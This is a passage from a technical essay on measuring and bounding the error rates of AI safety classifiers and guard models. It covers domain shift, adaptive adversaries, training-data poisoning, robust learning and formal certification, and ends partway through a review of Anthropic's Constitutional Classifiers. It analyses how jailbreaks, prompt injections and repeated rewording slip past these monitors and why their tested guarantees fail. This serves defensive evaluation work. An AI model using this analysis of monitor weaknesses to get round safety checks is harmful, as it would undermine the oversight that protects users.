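R_use(h) ≤ R_test(h) + ½d + λ.

R_test(h) is the risk on the distribution that the developer tested. The divergence d measures how differently pairs of classifiers in the class can behave on the two distributions:

d = 2·max over h, h′ of | P_test[h ≠ h′] − P_use[h ≠ h′] |.

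The last term, λ, is the lowest value of R_test + R_use that any single classifier in the class achieves. It is small only if one classifier does well on both distributions.

The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h*. In use, h can err only where h* errs or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in use exceeds the rate in the test by at most half the divergence, ½d. In the test, they disagree only where one of them errs. The risk of h in use is therefore at most its risk in the test, plus ½d, plus the two risks of h*, which sum to λ.

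The developer can estimate the divergence d without labels by training a classifier to tell test texts from real traffic. For linear probes, if the best such classifier is wrong about a share e of an even mixture of the two, ½d is at least 1 − 2e. An error of 5% would therefore add at least 90 points to the bound. For the divergence to add no more than 5 points, the best classifier must be wrong at least 47.5% of the time.

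When d is estimated from samples, the theorem adds another 4·√((2V·ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ))/m′), where m′ is the number of unlabelled texts from each distribution and V is the VC dimension. For the 32-feature probes, this is 103 points with 10,000 texts from each distribution and 12 points with a million. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) also notes that d is hard to estimate because it involves a maximum over all pairs of classifiers.

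Estimating λ requires labelled examples from actual use. Suppose a chemistry company considers questions about toxic compounds benign, while the test set labels them harmful. The questions from both sources could look exactly alike, so d would be zero, but no classifier could agree with both sets of labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that lowering the divergence may not be enough if no classifier has a low error on both samples.

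A developer can also apply the bound to harmful texts alone, which gives an upper limit on the miss rate. A program that flags everything makes no errors on these texts, so λ is zero if the class includes such a program. But the developer then needs a sample of the harmful texts that occur in use to estimate the divergence, and test sets usually come from elsewhere because developers lack such a sample.

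### Reweighting the test examples

Importance weighting is meant to correct the estimate by giving each test example a weight w(x) = p_use(x)/p_test(x), the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the test. The average of the weighted errors is an unbiased estimate of the risk in use, because p_test(x)·w(x) = p_use(x).

Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 harmful examples are in English and 500 are in other languages. A classifier misses 15 of the English ones (1%) and 25 of the others (5%), so its measured miss rate is 2%. If half the harmful prompts it receives in use are not in English, each English example gets a weight of ⅔ and each of the others a weight of 2, which gives a weighted miss rate of 3%.

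Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A standard approximation to the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², and that is 1,500 here. If 95% of the harmful prompts in use were not in English, the effective sample size would fall to about 550.

The method assumes that a given text has the same correct label in the test and in use, a condition called covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues contrast their theory with work on instance weighting because their bound allows the labelling rules to differ. In the example, the classifier must also have the same miss rate on non-English prompts in use as on those in the test. Unlabelled traffic cannot confirm either assumption.

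Every text that occurs in use must also have some chance of appearing in the held-out data. A jailbreak style that is absent from that data would need an infinite weight, so the estimate omits it. The developer also has to know the weights. Counting the languages in all traffic is easy, but counting them in harmful traffic requires finding the harmful prompts first.

### Withholding a whole dataset

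A developer who cannot check these assumptions can at least test a classifier on a source that supplied none of its training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract passwords, and ordinary emails and instructions. Fomin used linear probes on the activations of four language models as the classifiers.

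Fomin measured performance by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful texts caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. AUC equals the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. For leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin merged two datasets that shared a format, then withheld each dataset in turn and trained on the others.

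| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of harmful–benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Even the lower AUCs may be slightly too high, because Fomin chose the layer for the other three models by accuracy on the withheld datasets.

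The problem did not show up on conventional test sets. The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on the official test splits of six of the datasets. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, its accuracy was 99.5% on the official split and 79.4% when the whole dataset was withheld from training. The official split has 27,728 prompts, so Hoeffding's margin is 0.8 percentage points. The two figures come from somewhat different samples of Mosscap, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of 20 points.

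#### Shortcuts and attempted fixes

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a probe can label prompts from these 11 correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the Llama activations. It reached 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

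Fomin then withheld datasets to see how much each feature's weight in the probe shrank, and counted a feature as a shortcut if its weight fell to half or less in the worst case. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma, although the Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cutoff. Removing the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap. Datasets with a single label don't fully explain the gap, since it still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix harmful and benign prompts.

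None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap:

| Remedy | Change in overall result (points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that guesses the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Weighting examples by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
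| Balancing harmful and benign examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The average changes hide large effects on individual datasets. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, which contains injections in emails, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which contains injections in tool outputs. Some of the information that identifies a dataset probably also helps recognise attacks. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues suggests why training against a dataset-guessing network can help less than hoped. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains that this method is meant to reduce the divergence between sources, but changing the representation also changes λ, which may grow. Fomin's tuning was not exhaustive, so better settings may exist.

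#### The best candidate depends on the source

A candidate probe includes the choice of layer and token from which it reads activations. The next table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on withheld datasets for three of the seven settings that Fomin compared. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, and BIPIA contains instructions hidden in emails, code and tables.

| Withheld dataset | Layer 31, end of user message | Layer 31, final token | Layer 25, end of user message |
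|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 98.9% | 94.9% | 100.0% |
| LLMail | 71.4% | 29.1% | 72.1% |
| HarmBench | 42.8% | 65.0% | 44.5% |
| BIPIA | 63.1% | 63.3% | 14.2% |
| All 17, weighted by size | 81.8% | 78.9% | 74.2% |

A developer whose selection set resembled InjecAgent would choose layer 25, which missed no attacks in InjecAgent. On BIPIA, where 95% of the prompts are attacks, the same setting classified only 14.2% of prompts correctly. The union bound accounts for the chance that a setting does well on the selection set by luck, but not for differences between the attacks in that set and the attacks the classifier will face in use.

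Thresholds also transfer poorly. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across withheld datasets, so a threshold that meets a 1% ceiling on one source could fail badly on another.

### Public and newly written prompts

Young's November 2025 comparison of ten guard models shows a similar reversal. For nine of them, the paper gives separate results on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard's fall from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, mentioned earlier, took it from first place to fifth. The smallest Llama Guard rose from sixth, with 60.9%, to first, with 51.0%. Granite Guardian 3.2 rose from eighth to second, and its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points.

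Young suggests that these two guards may be better choices where new attacks are likely. This argument is weakened by the mix of prompts in the new set, which has 135 harmful prompts and 10 benign ones, so a program that flags everything would score 93%. The two guards that ranked highest on this set also had the highest false-positive rates in the full comparison, at 34–36%.

The published figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29–36% of the harmful new ones, so the composition of the test sets does not fully explain its decline. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, which probably accounts for part of the decline.

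The new set is also small, with 145 prompts. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points, which assumes the prompts are independent. But 75 of them use one of two framings, academic research or corporate business. If we treat the nine kinds of prompt as clusters and assume a correlation of 0.1 within each, the margin widens to about 15 points. The 1.3-point difference between the top two guards is therefore too small to show which is better.

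### What withheld sources can establish

Withholding whole sources tests whether what a classifier learned carries over to texts that other people collected in other formats. A candidate that fails has a weakness that a random split would have hidden. Even if a candidate passes, its error rate in actual use remains unknown, because public datasets are not a random sample of what users and attackers will write.

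Even if the datasets were independent draws, the sample size would be the number of datasets. The Llama probe's accuracy over Fomin's 17 datasets averages 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points. Under that assumption, the 95% interval for the average over new datasets is about 8 points on either side. The published interval for the probe's AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, is narrow because it was calculated as if the 105,000 prompts were independent. Accuracy on a single new dataset could vary far more than the average. If the next dataset were exchangeable with these 17, it would have roughly a 1 in 18 chance of a result below the worst so far, 42.8%.

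The result also depends on how much the developer withholds. When Fomin withheld AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of these direct harmful requests. It caught only 44.6% when both were withheld, apparently because training on either dataset helped it on the other. Fomin warns that datasets built by similar methods make the gap look too small, and that unrepresentative ones can mislead in either direction. Fixed datasets also don't measure how well the classifier handles an attacker who reacts to it.

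In the running example, the developer could assign each source entirely to the training set, the selection set or the final test set, and report the miss rate separately for each test source. The developer can estimate the false-positive rate from real traffic. If harm is rare, nearly all of a random sample of 8,000 logged prompts will be benign, and once people have labelled the sample, the exact interval applies directly to the period and product it came from. Estimates of the miss rate must still come from collected examples, because random traffic contains too few harmful prompts.

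## Inputs chosen by an adversary

The people who wrote the texts in a withheld source knew nothing about the classifier that the developer tests on them. Someone who wants an answer to a harmful request can try a text, see whether the classifier flags it, and use the result to write the next one. Such a person is an adaptive adversary, and the limits that held-out data place on the miss rate do not cover the texts they choose.

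### The premise that fails

The held-out guarantee rests on five premises:

1. The developer fixed the classifier before seeing the held-out labels, or corrected for choosing among candidates.
2. The held-out examples are independent draws from one distribution.
3. Their labels are correct.
4. The inputs in use come from that same distribution.
5. The distribution stays the same whichever classifier the developer deploys.

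Careful data collection can satisfy the first three assumptions. The fourth can fail without any adversary, for example when a product gains users in a new country, but a fresh sample of the new traffic fixes this. An adaptive adversary violates the fifth, and a fresh sample helps only until the developer deploys a classifier chosen on it, because the adversary then responds to the new classifier.

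The held-out error estimates the risk of the classifier h on a fixed distribution D. When an adversary chooses the inputs, they come from a distribution D(h) that depends on h. Hoeffding's inequality and the exact binomial limits still hold for D, but they don't bound the risk on D(h).

The adversary does not need a copy of the classifier. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions, so they do not consider secrecy a robust defence.

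### Rare texts that always pass

Most classifiers are deterministic, so they give the same text the same verdict every time. For such a classifier, a miss rate of 0.1% means that 0.1% of the harmful texts in the tested distribution always pass, not that every harmful text has a 0.1% chance of passing. An adversary who finds a text that passes can use it as often as they like.

Training does little to remove such texts. Kearns and Li observe in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learning algorithm can in effect ignore examples that are extremely unlikely to occur in training, because they add almost nothing to the error. For example, the largest guard model in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) caught all 100 harmful test prompts at a threshold of 0.80, but gave another prompt that the researchers knew to be harmful a score of 0.003. The two results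 are compatible, since a test with no misses on 100 prompts still leaves an upper limit of at least 3.0% on the miss rate.

Fomin cites work in which adaptive testing found weaknesses in published defences that fixed test sets had missed.

### A thousand attempts

Suppose an adversary cannot learn anything from earlier attempts and just keeps drawing new harmful texts from the tested distribution. If the miss rate is p, the probability of at least one miss in k independent attempts is

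1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a miss rate of 0.1%, this is about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

A test with no misses on 2,000 harmful examples does not rule out such odds. It puts an upper limit of 0.15% on the miss rate, and at that rate the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 attempts is 78%. The miss rate would have to be about 0.005% to bring that chance below 5%, and showing this would take roughly 58,400 independent harmful examples without a miss.

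Real attempts are rarely independent. If the classifier treated 1,000 versions of one request identically, they would all pass or all fail, and the chance of success would be only 0.1%. An adversary who learns from each refusal may have a chance well above 63%. A real adversary's chance of success can therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives, but the formula shows that a low miss rate per text gives little protection against someone with many attempts.

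The developer can limit the number of attempts. If an account loses access after ten flags, an adversary making independent attempts has only about a 1% chance of getting a prompt past the classifier before then. This works only if the developer can tell which attempts come from the same person. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a benign user would also lose access after about 10,000 prompts on average.

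### Why benign traffic is more predictable

Most people with benign requests have no reason to change their prompts in response to the classifier. In the model that Hardt and colleagues use, a person can, with some effort, alter an input to get it accepted, but someone whose input is already accepted leaves it unchanged. In the running example, a classifier flags 8 of 8,000 benign prompts, so the people who wrote the other 7,992 have nothing to gain from rewording them.

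Users whose benign prompts are flagged may reword them or give up. Both responses lower the false-positive rate the developer later observes, although the filter has still inconvenienced those users. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate, 0.04% to 0.20%, is therefore more likely to remain valid than the interval for the miss rate.

The measured false-positive rate can still be wrong if the product's users change or if somebody deliberately causes false alarms. A developer who retrains the classifier in response to attacks also needs to measure the false-positive rate again on a new sample of ordinary traffic.

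### Guarantees against limited adversaries

Learning theory can still provide guarantees if we limit what the adversary may do. Each of the following results assumes a different limit and requires a different amount of data.

#### Corrupting the training examples

Kearns and Li consider an adversary who corrupts training examples. Each example is clean with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the adversary replaces it with anything they like. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows everything the algorithm has done so far. A developer who trains on user conversations or public jailbreak collections might face a similar problem.

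Their theorem concerns the largest η at which an algorithm can still guarantee a risk below ε. For nearly every class of classifiers, including linear probes, η must be less than

ε/(1 + ε),

however much data the algorithm has. A guaranteed risk below 1% thus requires the adversary to control less than 0.99% of the examples, or about 990 of 100,000.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the proof using a single disputed text. Suppose two rules agree on everything except one text, which has probability ε. The text appears in clean examples with its correct label at a rate of (1 − η)ε, and the adversary presents it with the opposite label at a rate of η. When η = ε/(1 + ε), the two rates are equal. The data then has the same distribution whichever rule is correct, so more data doesn't help the algorithm choose between them, and a wrong choice gives it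 a risk of ε.

On the positive side, Kearns and Li show that choosing the classifier with nearly the fewest training errors is enough when η is below ε/4 and the sample is large enough. For a 1% risk, that means fewer than about 250 bad examples in 100,000. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* gives the price of approaching the theoretical limit. If η falls short of it by Δ, an algorithm needs on the order of

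ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, where d is the VC dimension. For 32-feature probes and ε = 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 49,000 examples when the adversary controls 0.90% of the data and 1.3 million when they control 0.98%.

Computing time adds another restriction. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a general method that runs in polynomial time tolerates a share of only about log(s)/s, where s is the number of examples the algorithm would need without an adversary. If s is 10,000, that is roughly 0.1%.

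*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that classifiers that answer at random on some texts can halve the best achievable risk, which is η/(1 − η) for deterministic classifiers. With 1% of the data corrupted (η = 0.01), the risk falls from 1.01% to 0.51%. The gain comes from texts like the disputed one, where a deterministic classifier may always be wrong, while a random answer is wrong half the time. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

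A randomised classifier is a poor choice for a safety filter that allows repeated attempts. If the filter passes a harmful text half the time, the text has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Blanc also considers an adversary who sees the whole sample before choosing which share η to corrupt, and who can force a risk of 2η on deterministic classifiers and 1.5η on randomised ones.

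All these results bound the classifier's average risk. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic work does not cover an adversary who corrupts training data to cause errors on particular inputs. Somebody who wants one specific request to pass may not care about the average risk. A test on clean held-out examples still measures that average correctly, even if the training data was corrupted.

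#### Altering the input

In adversarially robust learning, the training data are clean and the adversary acts after deployment. Nature draws a text x with label y from a fixed distribution, and the adversary replaces x with any member of a set U(x) of permitted variants. The robust risk is the probability that at least one variant fools the classifier:

R_U(h) = P[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ].

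This definition makes held-out testing possible again because, for a fixed classifier, the adversary's choices don't affect whether an original text has a variant that fools it. Suppose the developer can list 1,000 variants of each of the 2,000 harmful held-out prompts, and the classifier flags all two million texts. The sample size is still 2,000, because the variants of one prompt are not separate draws, so the exact 95% upper limit on the robust miss rate is 0.15%. This limit holds even if the adversary knows the classifier and picks the worst of the 1,000 variants for every new prompt.

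The guarantee holds only if the developer checks every permitted variant, because a search can miss a harmful one. The original prompt must also come from the tested distribution, so the guarantee does not cover an adversary who is free to choose that prompt too.

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, ask how many examples it takes to learn a robust classifier. They treat a classifier as automatically wrong on any text whose variants receive different verdicts, and define an adversarial VC dimension for the resulting class. If this dimension is d, the number of examples needed for a robust risk within ε of the best in the class is at most

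C·( d·log(d/ε) + log(1/δ) )/ε²,

where C is a universal constant.

The dimension of linear classifiers stays the same when an adversary can move the features a limited distance. The 32-feature probes still have a dimension of 33, so the bound on the number of examples is the same as without an adversary. If C were 1, a gap of 5 points would require about 87,000 examples. The lowest achievable risk can still rise, because harmful and benign texts that lie close together may become impossible to separate.

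For other classes, robust learning can be much harder. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class with VC dimension 1 that no algorithm can learn robustly if it must return a member of the class. For every such algorithm and any sample size, there is a version of the problem where the class contains a perfect robust classifier, yet the algorithm has at least a 1 in 7 chance of returning one with a robust risk above 12.5%.

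The construction starts from a class of classifiers that all label the original texts correctly. Each one mislabels its own secret set of variants, so the original texts and their labels aren't enough to tell which classifier is safe. A more complicated classifier, the majority vote of any three members of the class, solves this problem. It labels every variant correctly because no two members mislabel the same one.

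Montasser and colleagues turn voting into a general method that trains robust classifiers on many small subsets of the data, then combines them so that a majority is right on every variant of every training text. This works for any class of finite VC dimension, but the sample needed can grow exponentially with that dimension. For linear classifiers, the sample grows roughly with the square of the dimension. If each text has at most k variants, another version of their bound grows roughly with log k, so going from a thousand variants to a million about doubles the bound.

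#### Paying to change the input

Hardt and colleagues assign a cost to changing an input instead of fixing the set of variants. After the developer publishes a classifier, each person changes their input if doing so gets it accepted at a cost below the value of acceptance, which is 2 in their model. The developer wants the final decisions to match the correct labels of the original inputs.

Their main positive result covers separable costs, which have the form

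c(x, z) = max{ 0, c₂(z) − c₁(x) }

for changing x into z. If a class of classifiers is learnable without strategic behaviour, their algorithm comes within ε of the best achievable accuracy, using a number of examples that is polynomial in the original sample size, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

Suppose harmful prompts score at least 60 for harm, benign ones score at most 30, and people will reword a prompt to get it past the classifier if that means lowering its score by less than 40 points. A threshold of 50 would catch every original harmful prompt but miss many reworded ones. If the developer flags every prompt that scores 20 or more, no harmful prompt can get through, because its score would have to fall by more than 40 points. Benign prompts that score between 20 and 30 would be flagged as originally written, but a little rewording can get them through.

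Accuracy is perfect in the model, but part of the burden of the defence falls on benign users who score between 20 and 30, because they must reword their prompts. Those who do not become false positives.

The developer must also know the cost function. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues estimated costs from the revenue that spammers would lose by changing their messages. Their method beat a standard classifier even with little strategic behaviour and substantial errors in the assumed costs. A harmful request may also lose its value if it is changed too much, but the cost of rewording prompts is hard to estimate and can fall quickly as tools improve.

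For general costs, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even finding a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve, is intractable under a similar assumption.

#### Changing the population

Performative prediction covers any case where deploying a classifier changes the inputs it receives, whether or not anyone intends harm. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) credits Perdomo and colleagues (2020) with formalising the idea. A classifier is performatively stable if it is the best one for the distribution of inputs that results from deploying it, so retraining on new traffic would leave it unchanged.

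Suppose that deploying a threshold of t produces traffic for which the best threshold is 20 + 0.5t. A developer who starts at 60 and keeps retraining will move to 50, 45 and 42.5, approaching a stable threshold of 40. If a one-point change in the deployed threshold shifted the best threshold by more than one point, retraining would move away from the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data distribution responds weakly enough to changes in the classifier. Each round requires newly labelled examples from the traffic that the latest classifier produced.

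A stable classifier, one that is the best response to the traffic it produces, may not be safe. Another classifier might have produced less harmful traffic and made fewer errors. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor's probabilities can match the outcomes it brings about, even within many subgroups, while its performative risk, the risk on the distribution it produces, is as high as possible.

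The conditions for convergence also seem unlikely to hold against determined adversaries, because they may switch suddenly to a new kind of input after a small change in the classifier. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues for continuous institutional engagement instead of a search for equilibrium. For a safety filter, that would presumably mean regularly monitoring and revising it.

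#### Choosing every input in sequence

Online learning does not assume that inputs are i.i.d. An adversary chooses each text after seeing all the earlier predictions, the classifier labels it, and the developer then learns the correct label. The guarantee is an upper bound on the classifier's total number of mistakes.

Suppose one of the developer's 50 candidates is always right, but nobody knows which. The developer can follow the majority vote of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far. Every time the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates are wrong too, and the developer removes them. The number remaining falls from 50 to at most 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1, so the vote makes at most five mistakes, even over millions of adversarial inputs. With N candidates, the vote makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

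*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) attributes the setting to Littlestone (1988), who showed that a quantity now called the Littlestone dimension determines whether a class is learnable in this way. The Littlestone dimension can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small. Thresholds on a continuous score have VC dimension 1, but an adversary can always choose a score in the middle of the still-undecided range and make the prediction wrong. If the developer allows only 1,000 thresholds, the adversary can force at most nine mistakes.

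When no candidate is perfect, a randomised weighted vote can still do almost as well as the best one. With N candidates and T inputs, its expected number of mistakes exceeds the best candidate's by at most √((T/2)·ln N). For 50 candidates and a million inputs, that is at most about 1,400 extra mistakes.

The mistake bound requires a correct label after every prediction. Users may complain about false positives, but somebody whose harmful request got through is unlikely to report it. The developer would need another way to find misses, such as human review of the texts that passed, and each miss does its harm before it is corrected. The bound also doesn't control which texts the classifier misses, and five misses may be too many if the subject is dangerous enough.

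### Whether a simpler classifier helps

Several of these results favour simplicity. When the share of corrupted training data is near the tolerable limit, the number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension. In online learning, the bound on mistakes grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, so a shorter list has a stronger guarantee. A linear classifier is also easier to check, because if an adversary can change each feature by at most γ, the score can change by at most γ·Σ|wᵢ|, where the wᵢ are the weights. No comparably short calculation gives the exact maximum change for a deep network.

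Strategic classification provides a less obvious argument. When costs are separable, a person whose prompt is flagged needs only the lowest-cost text that passes. The outcome depends on whether the person can switch to that text at an acceptable cost, so the rest of an intricate boundary has no effect. An elaborate classifier is therefore equivalent to a single cutoff on c₁(x), the part of the cost that depends on the original prompt, and a developer who knows the costs can choose that cutoff directly.

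Montasser and colleagues, however, construct cases where a VC dimension of 1 does not help against an adversary, and cases where a vote among members of a class is robust even though no single member is. Blanc likewise proves that when training data is corrupted, reaching the lowest achievable error can require a combination of classifiers that lies outside the original class. A 32-feature probe also misses any evidence of harm that does not affect its features, so an adversary may have many ways to change a text without raising its score.

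Cullina and colleagues show that the adversarial VC dimension can be larger or smaller than the ordinary one. For example, if the adversary can change 12 of 32 features without limit, the dimension drops from 33 to 21, because a robust classifier has to ignore those 12. The guarantee then needs fewer examples, but the classifier has less information and may have a much higher risk.

As with ordinary inputs, low complexity makes the error rate against an adversary easier to estimate but does not lower it. Choosing a classifier by its ordinary training error plus a complexity penalty gives no reason to expect that the simplest candidate will resist an adversary. To account for an adversary, the developer would have to measure training error on the worst permitted variants of the training inputs and base the penalty on the complexity of the classifier class with the adversary's changes included.

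### Formal guarantees for guard models

Formal verification tries to prove that a classifier behaves correctly on every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tested. In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues applied it to guard models they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. A region of similar texts is hard to define because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so they defined regions in the space of activations just before each model's final score.

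They ran 10,000 known harmful texts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic statements about groups of people, through each model. They then drew a box around the resulting activations, with its sides aligned to the main directions in which these varied. The last step of each classifier is a weighted sum followed by a function that always increases, so the lowest score in the box occurs at a corner. If feature i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ in the box, the lowest weighted sum is

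z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

where b is a constant. If the score at that corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. This takes one pass through the features and involves no approximation.

Kezins and colleagues found counterexamples for all three classifiers, both with one large box and with several smaller ones, and at both thresholds they tried. Each counterexample is a point in activation space that they could not convert back into text, so there may be no text that produces it. However, some of the harmful texts used to build the boxes also scored far too low. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against balanced thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80.

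These low scores make the failure of the single boxes less informative. A box drawn around all 10,000 texts contains the ones the classifier misses, so it was bound to fail. Running the classifier on the texts would have shown the same problem.

The second method replaces the boxes with a probability distribution. Kezins and colleagues fitted one to three bell-shaped (Gaussian) components to the harmful activations and calculated the share of the fitted distribution that scores above the threshold, which they call the certified coverage. The table lists the certified coverage for each classifier, along with counts of test prompts calculated from the published accuracy figures.

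| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful prompts caught (of 100) | Benign prompts flagged (of 100) | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |

Coverage alone is a poor basis for choosing among these classifiers, because a program that flags everything would have 100% coverage. At the balanced thresholds, GPT-2 has the highest coverage but flags a quarter of benign prompts. At the lower threshold, BERT's coverage rises from 55% to 100%, but it flags more than half of benign prompts.

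The certificates also depend on how well the fitted distribution describes harmful activations. If it were accurate, certified coverage should be close to the share of harmful prompts that the classifier catches, but for BERT the certified coverage is 55% and the share caught is 86%. The 86% is somewhat optimistic because Kezins and colleagues set the thresholds on the same test prompts, but that probably cannot explain a 31-point gap. BERT's 100% is also a rounded probability under the fitted model, and at least one of the 10,000 harmful texts scored 0.070, below even the lower threshold of 0.13.

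The main limit is that the regions come from known harmful prompts. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that a category missing from the collection, such as help with weapons or self-harm, receives no certificate. Their proof also covers only the final scoring step, not the network that turns text into activations, so it does not show that a new harmful text will fall inside a certified region. The certificate therefore does not prevent an adversary from choosing a text that falls outside those regions.

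## How Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were chosen and tested

Anthropic has published how it set the thresholds of its Constitutional Classifiers, how the classifiers performed on fixed test sets and what happened when it paid people to attack them, so outsiders can check which guarantees apply to a real system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes the first generation. The constitution is a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed and which is forbidden. A language model wrote harmful and harmless examples to fit the rules, and the developers trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

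The version with the most detailed published error rates targeted chemical weapons. It used two classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### The selection data

Every pair of thresholds, one for requests and one for answers, is a separate candidate. Sharma and colleagues swept over the pairs and chose the one that caught the most attempts in a set of jailbreaks, subject to three limits on false positives:

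- at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs
- at most 5% on single-turn WildChat requests
- at most 5 points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals

Neyman–Pearson classification addresses the same kind of problem but limits the true error rate, while these limits apply to the measured rate. If the multi-turn sample had 5,000 conversations, the first limit would allow 25 extra refusals. To be 95% confident that the true rise was no more than 0.5 points, the developers could allow only 16 extra refusals. The paper's description of the sweep doesn't include the sample sizes or the number of threshold pairs.

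The next table shows which data went into the choice and which into the headline results.

| Data | Use | Separate from the threshold sweep? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts on ten chemical-weapons questions | Detection rate to maximise | No |
| WildChat and OR-Bench | Limits on false positives | No |
| 5,681 of the jailbreak attempts | Reported detection rate | Not stated |
| 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Reported rise in refusals | Apparently yes |

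The 5,681 attempts use jailbreak methods that the developers did not use to augment the training data, so they are held out from training. However, they belong to the larger jailbreak set, and the description of the sweep mentions no separate part of that set for choosing thresholds. If the sweep included these attempts, the reported detection rate was measured on data used to choose the thresholds and is not a final test result.

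Tuning two thresholds on thousands of attempts probably adds little bias. Even with 10,000 threshold pairs, the union bound would raise Hoeffding's margin for 5,681 independent attempts only from 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points. Repeatedly developing the classifiers against the same attempts could add more bias. Sharma and colleagues recommend building an evaluation set that is reliable for "hill climbing", meaning repeated changes to raise a score, and updating the constitution in response to weaknesses the evaluations reveal. This is sensible engineering, but it reuses the evaluation data adaptively, so a margin based on the number of threshold pairs would not cover it.

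### What the held-out jailbreaks measured

Claude refused 14% of the held-out attempts without classifiers and more than 95% with them. In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic reported that 4.4% of attempts against the guarded system succeeded, but described the test as 10,000 synthetic prompts. If the 4.4% figure applies to the 5,681 attempts, about 250 succeeded, and the exact 95% confidence interval is 3.9% to 5.0%.

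That interval assumes the attempts are independent, but they all involve the same ten questions. There are about 568 attempts per question, so if attempts at the same question had a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size would be about 190 and the interval would widen to roughly 2% to 8%. The 0.05 is hypothetical, and ten questions are too few to estimate the correlation well.

The held-out attempts were also new only to the input classifier. Their unfamiliar methods change the request, so they test whether that classifier can handle requests unlike its training data, but the answers they produce may look ordinary. The output classifiers did better on the held-out attempts than on the others. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the held-out methods more often damaged the model's answers, which made the answers look more suspicious.

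### The rise in refusals

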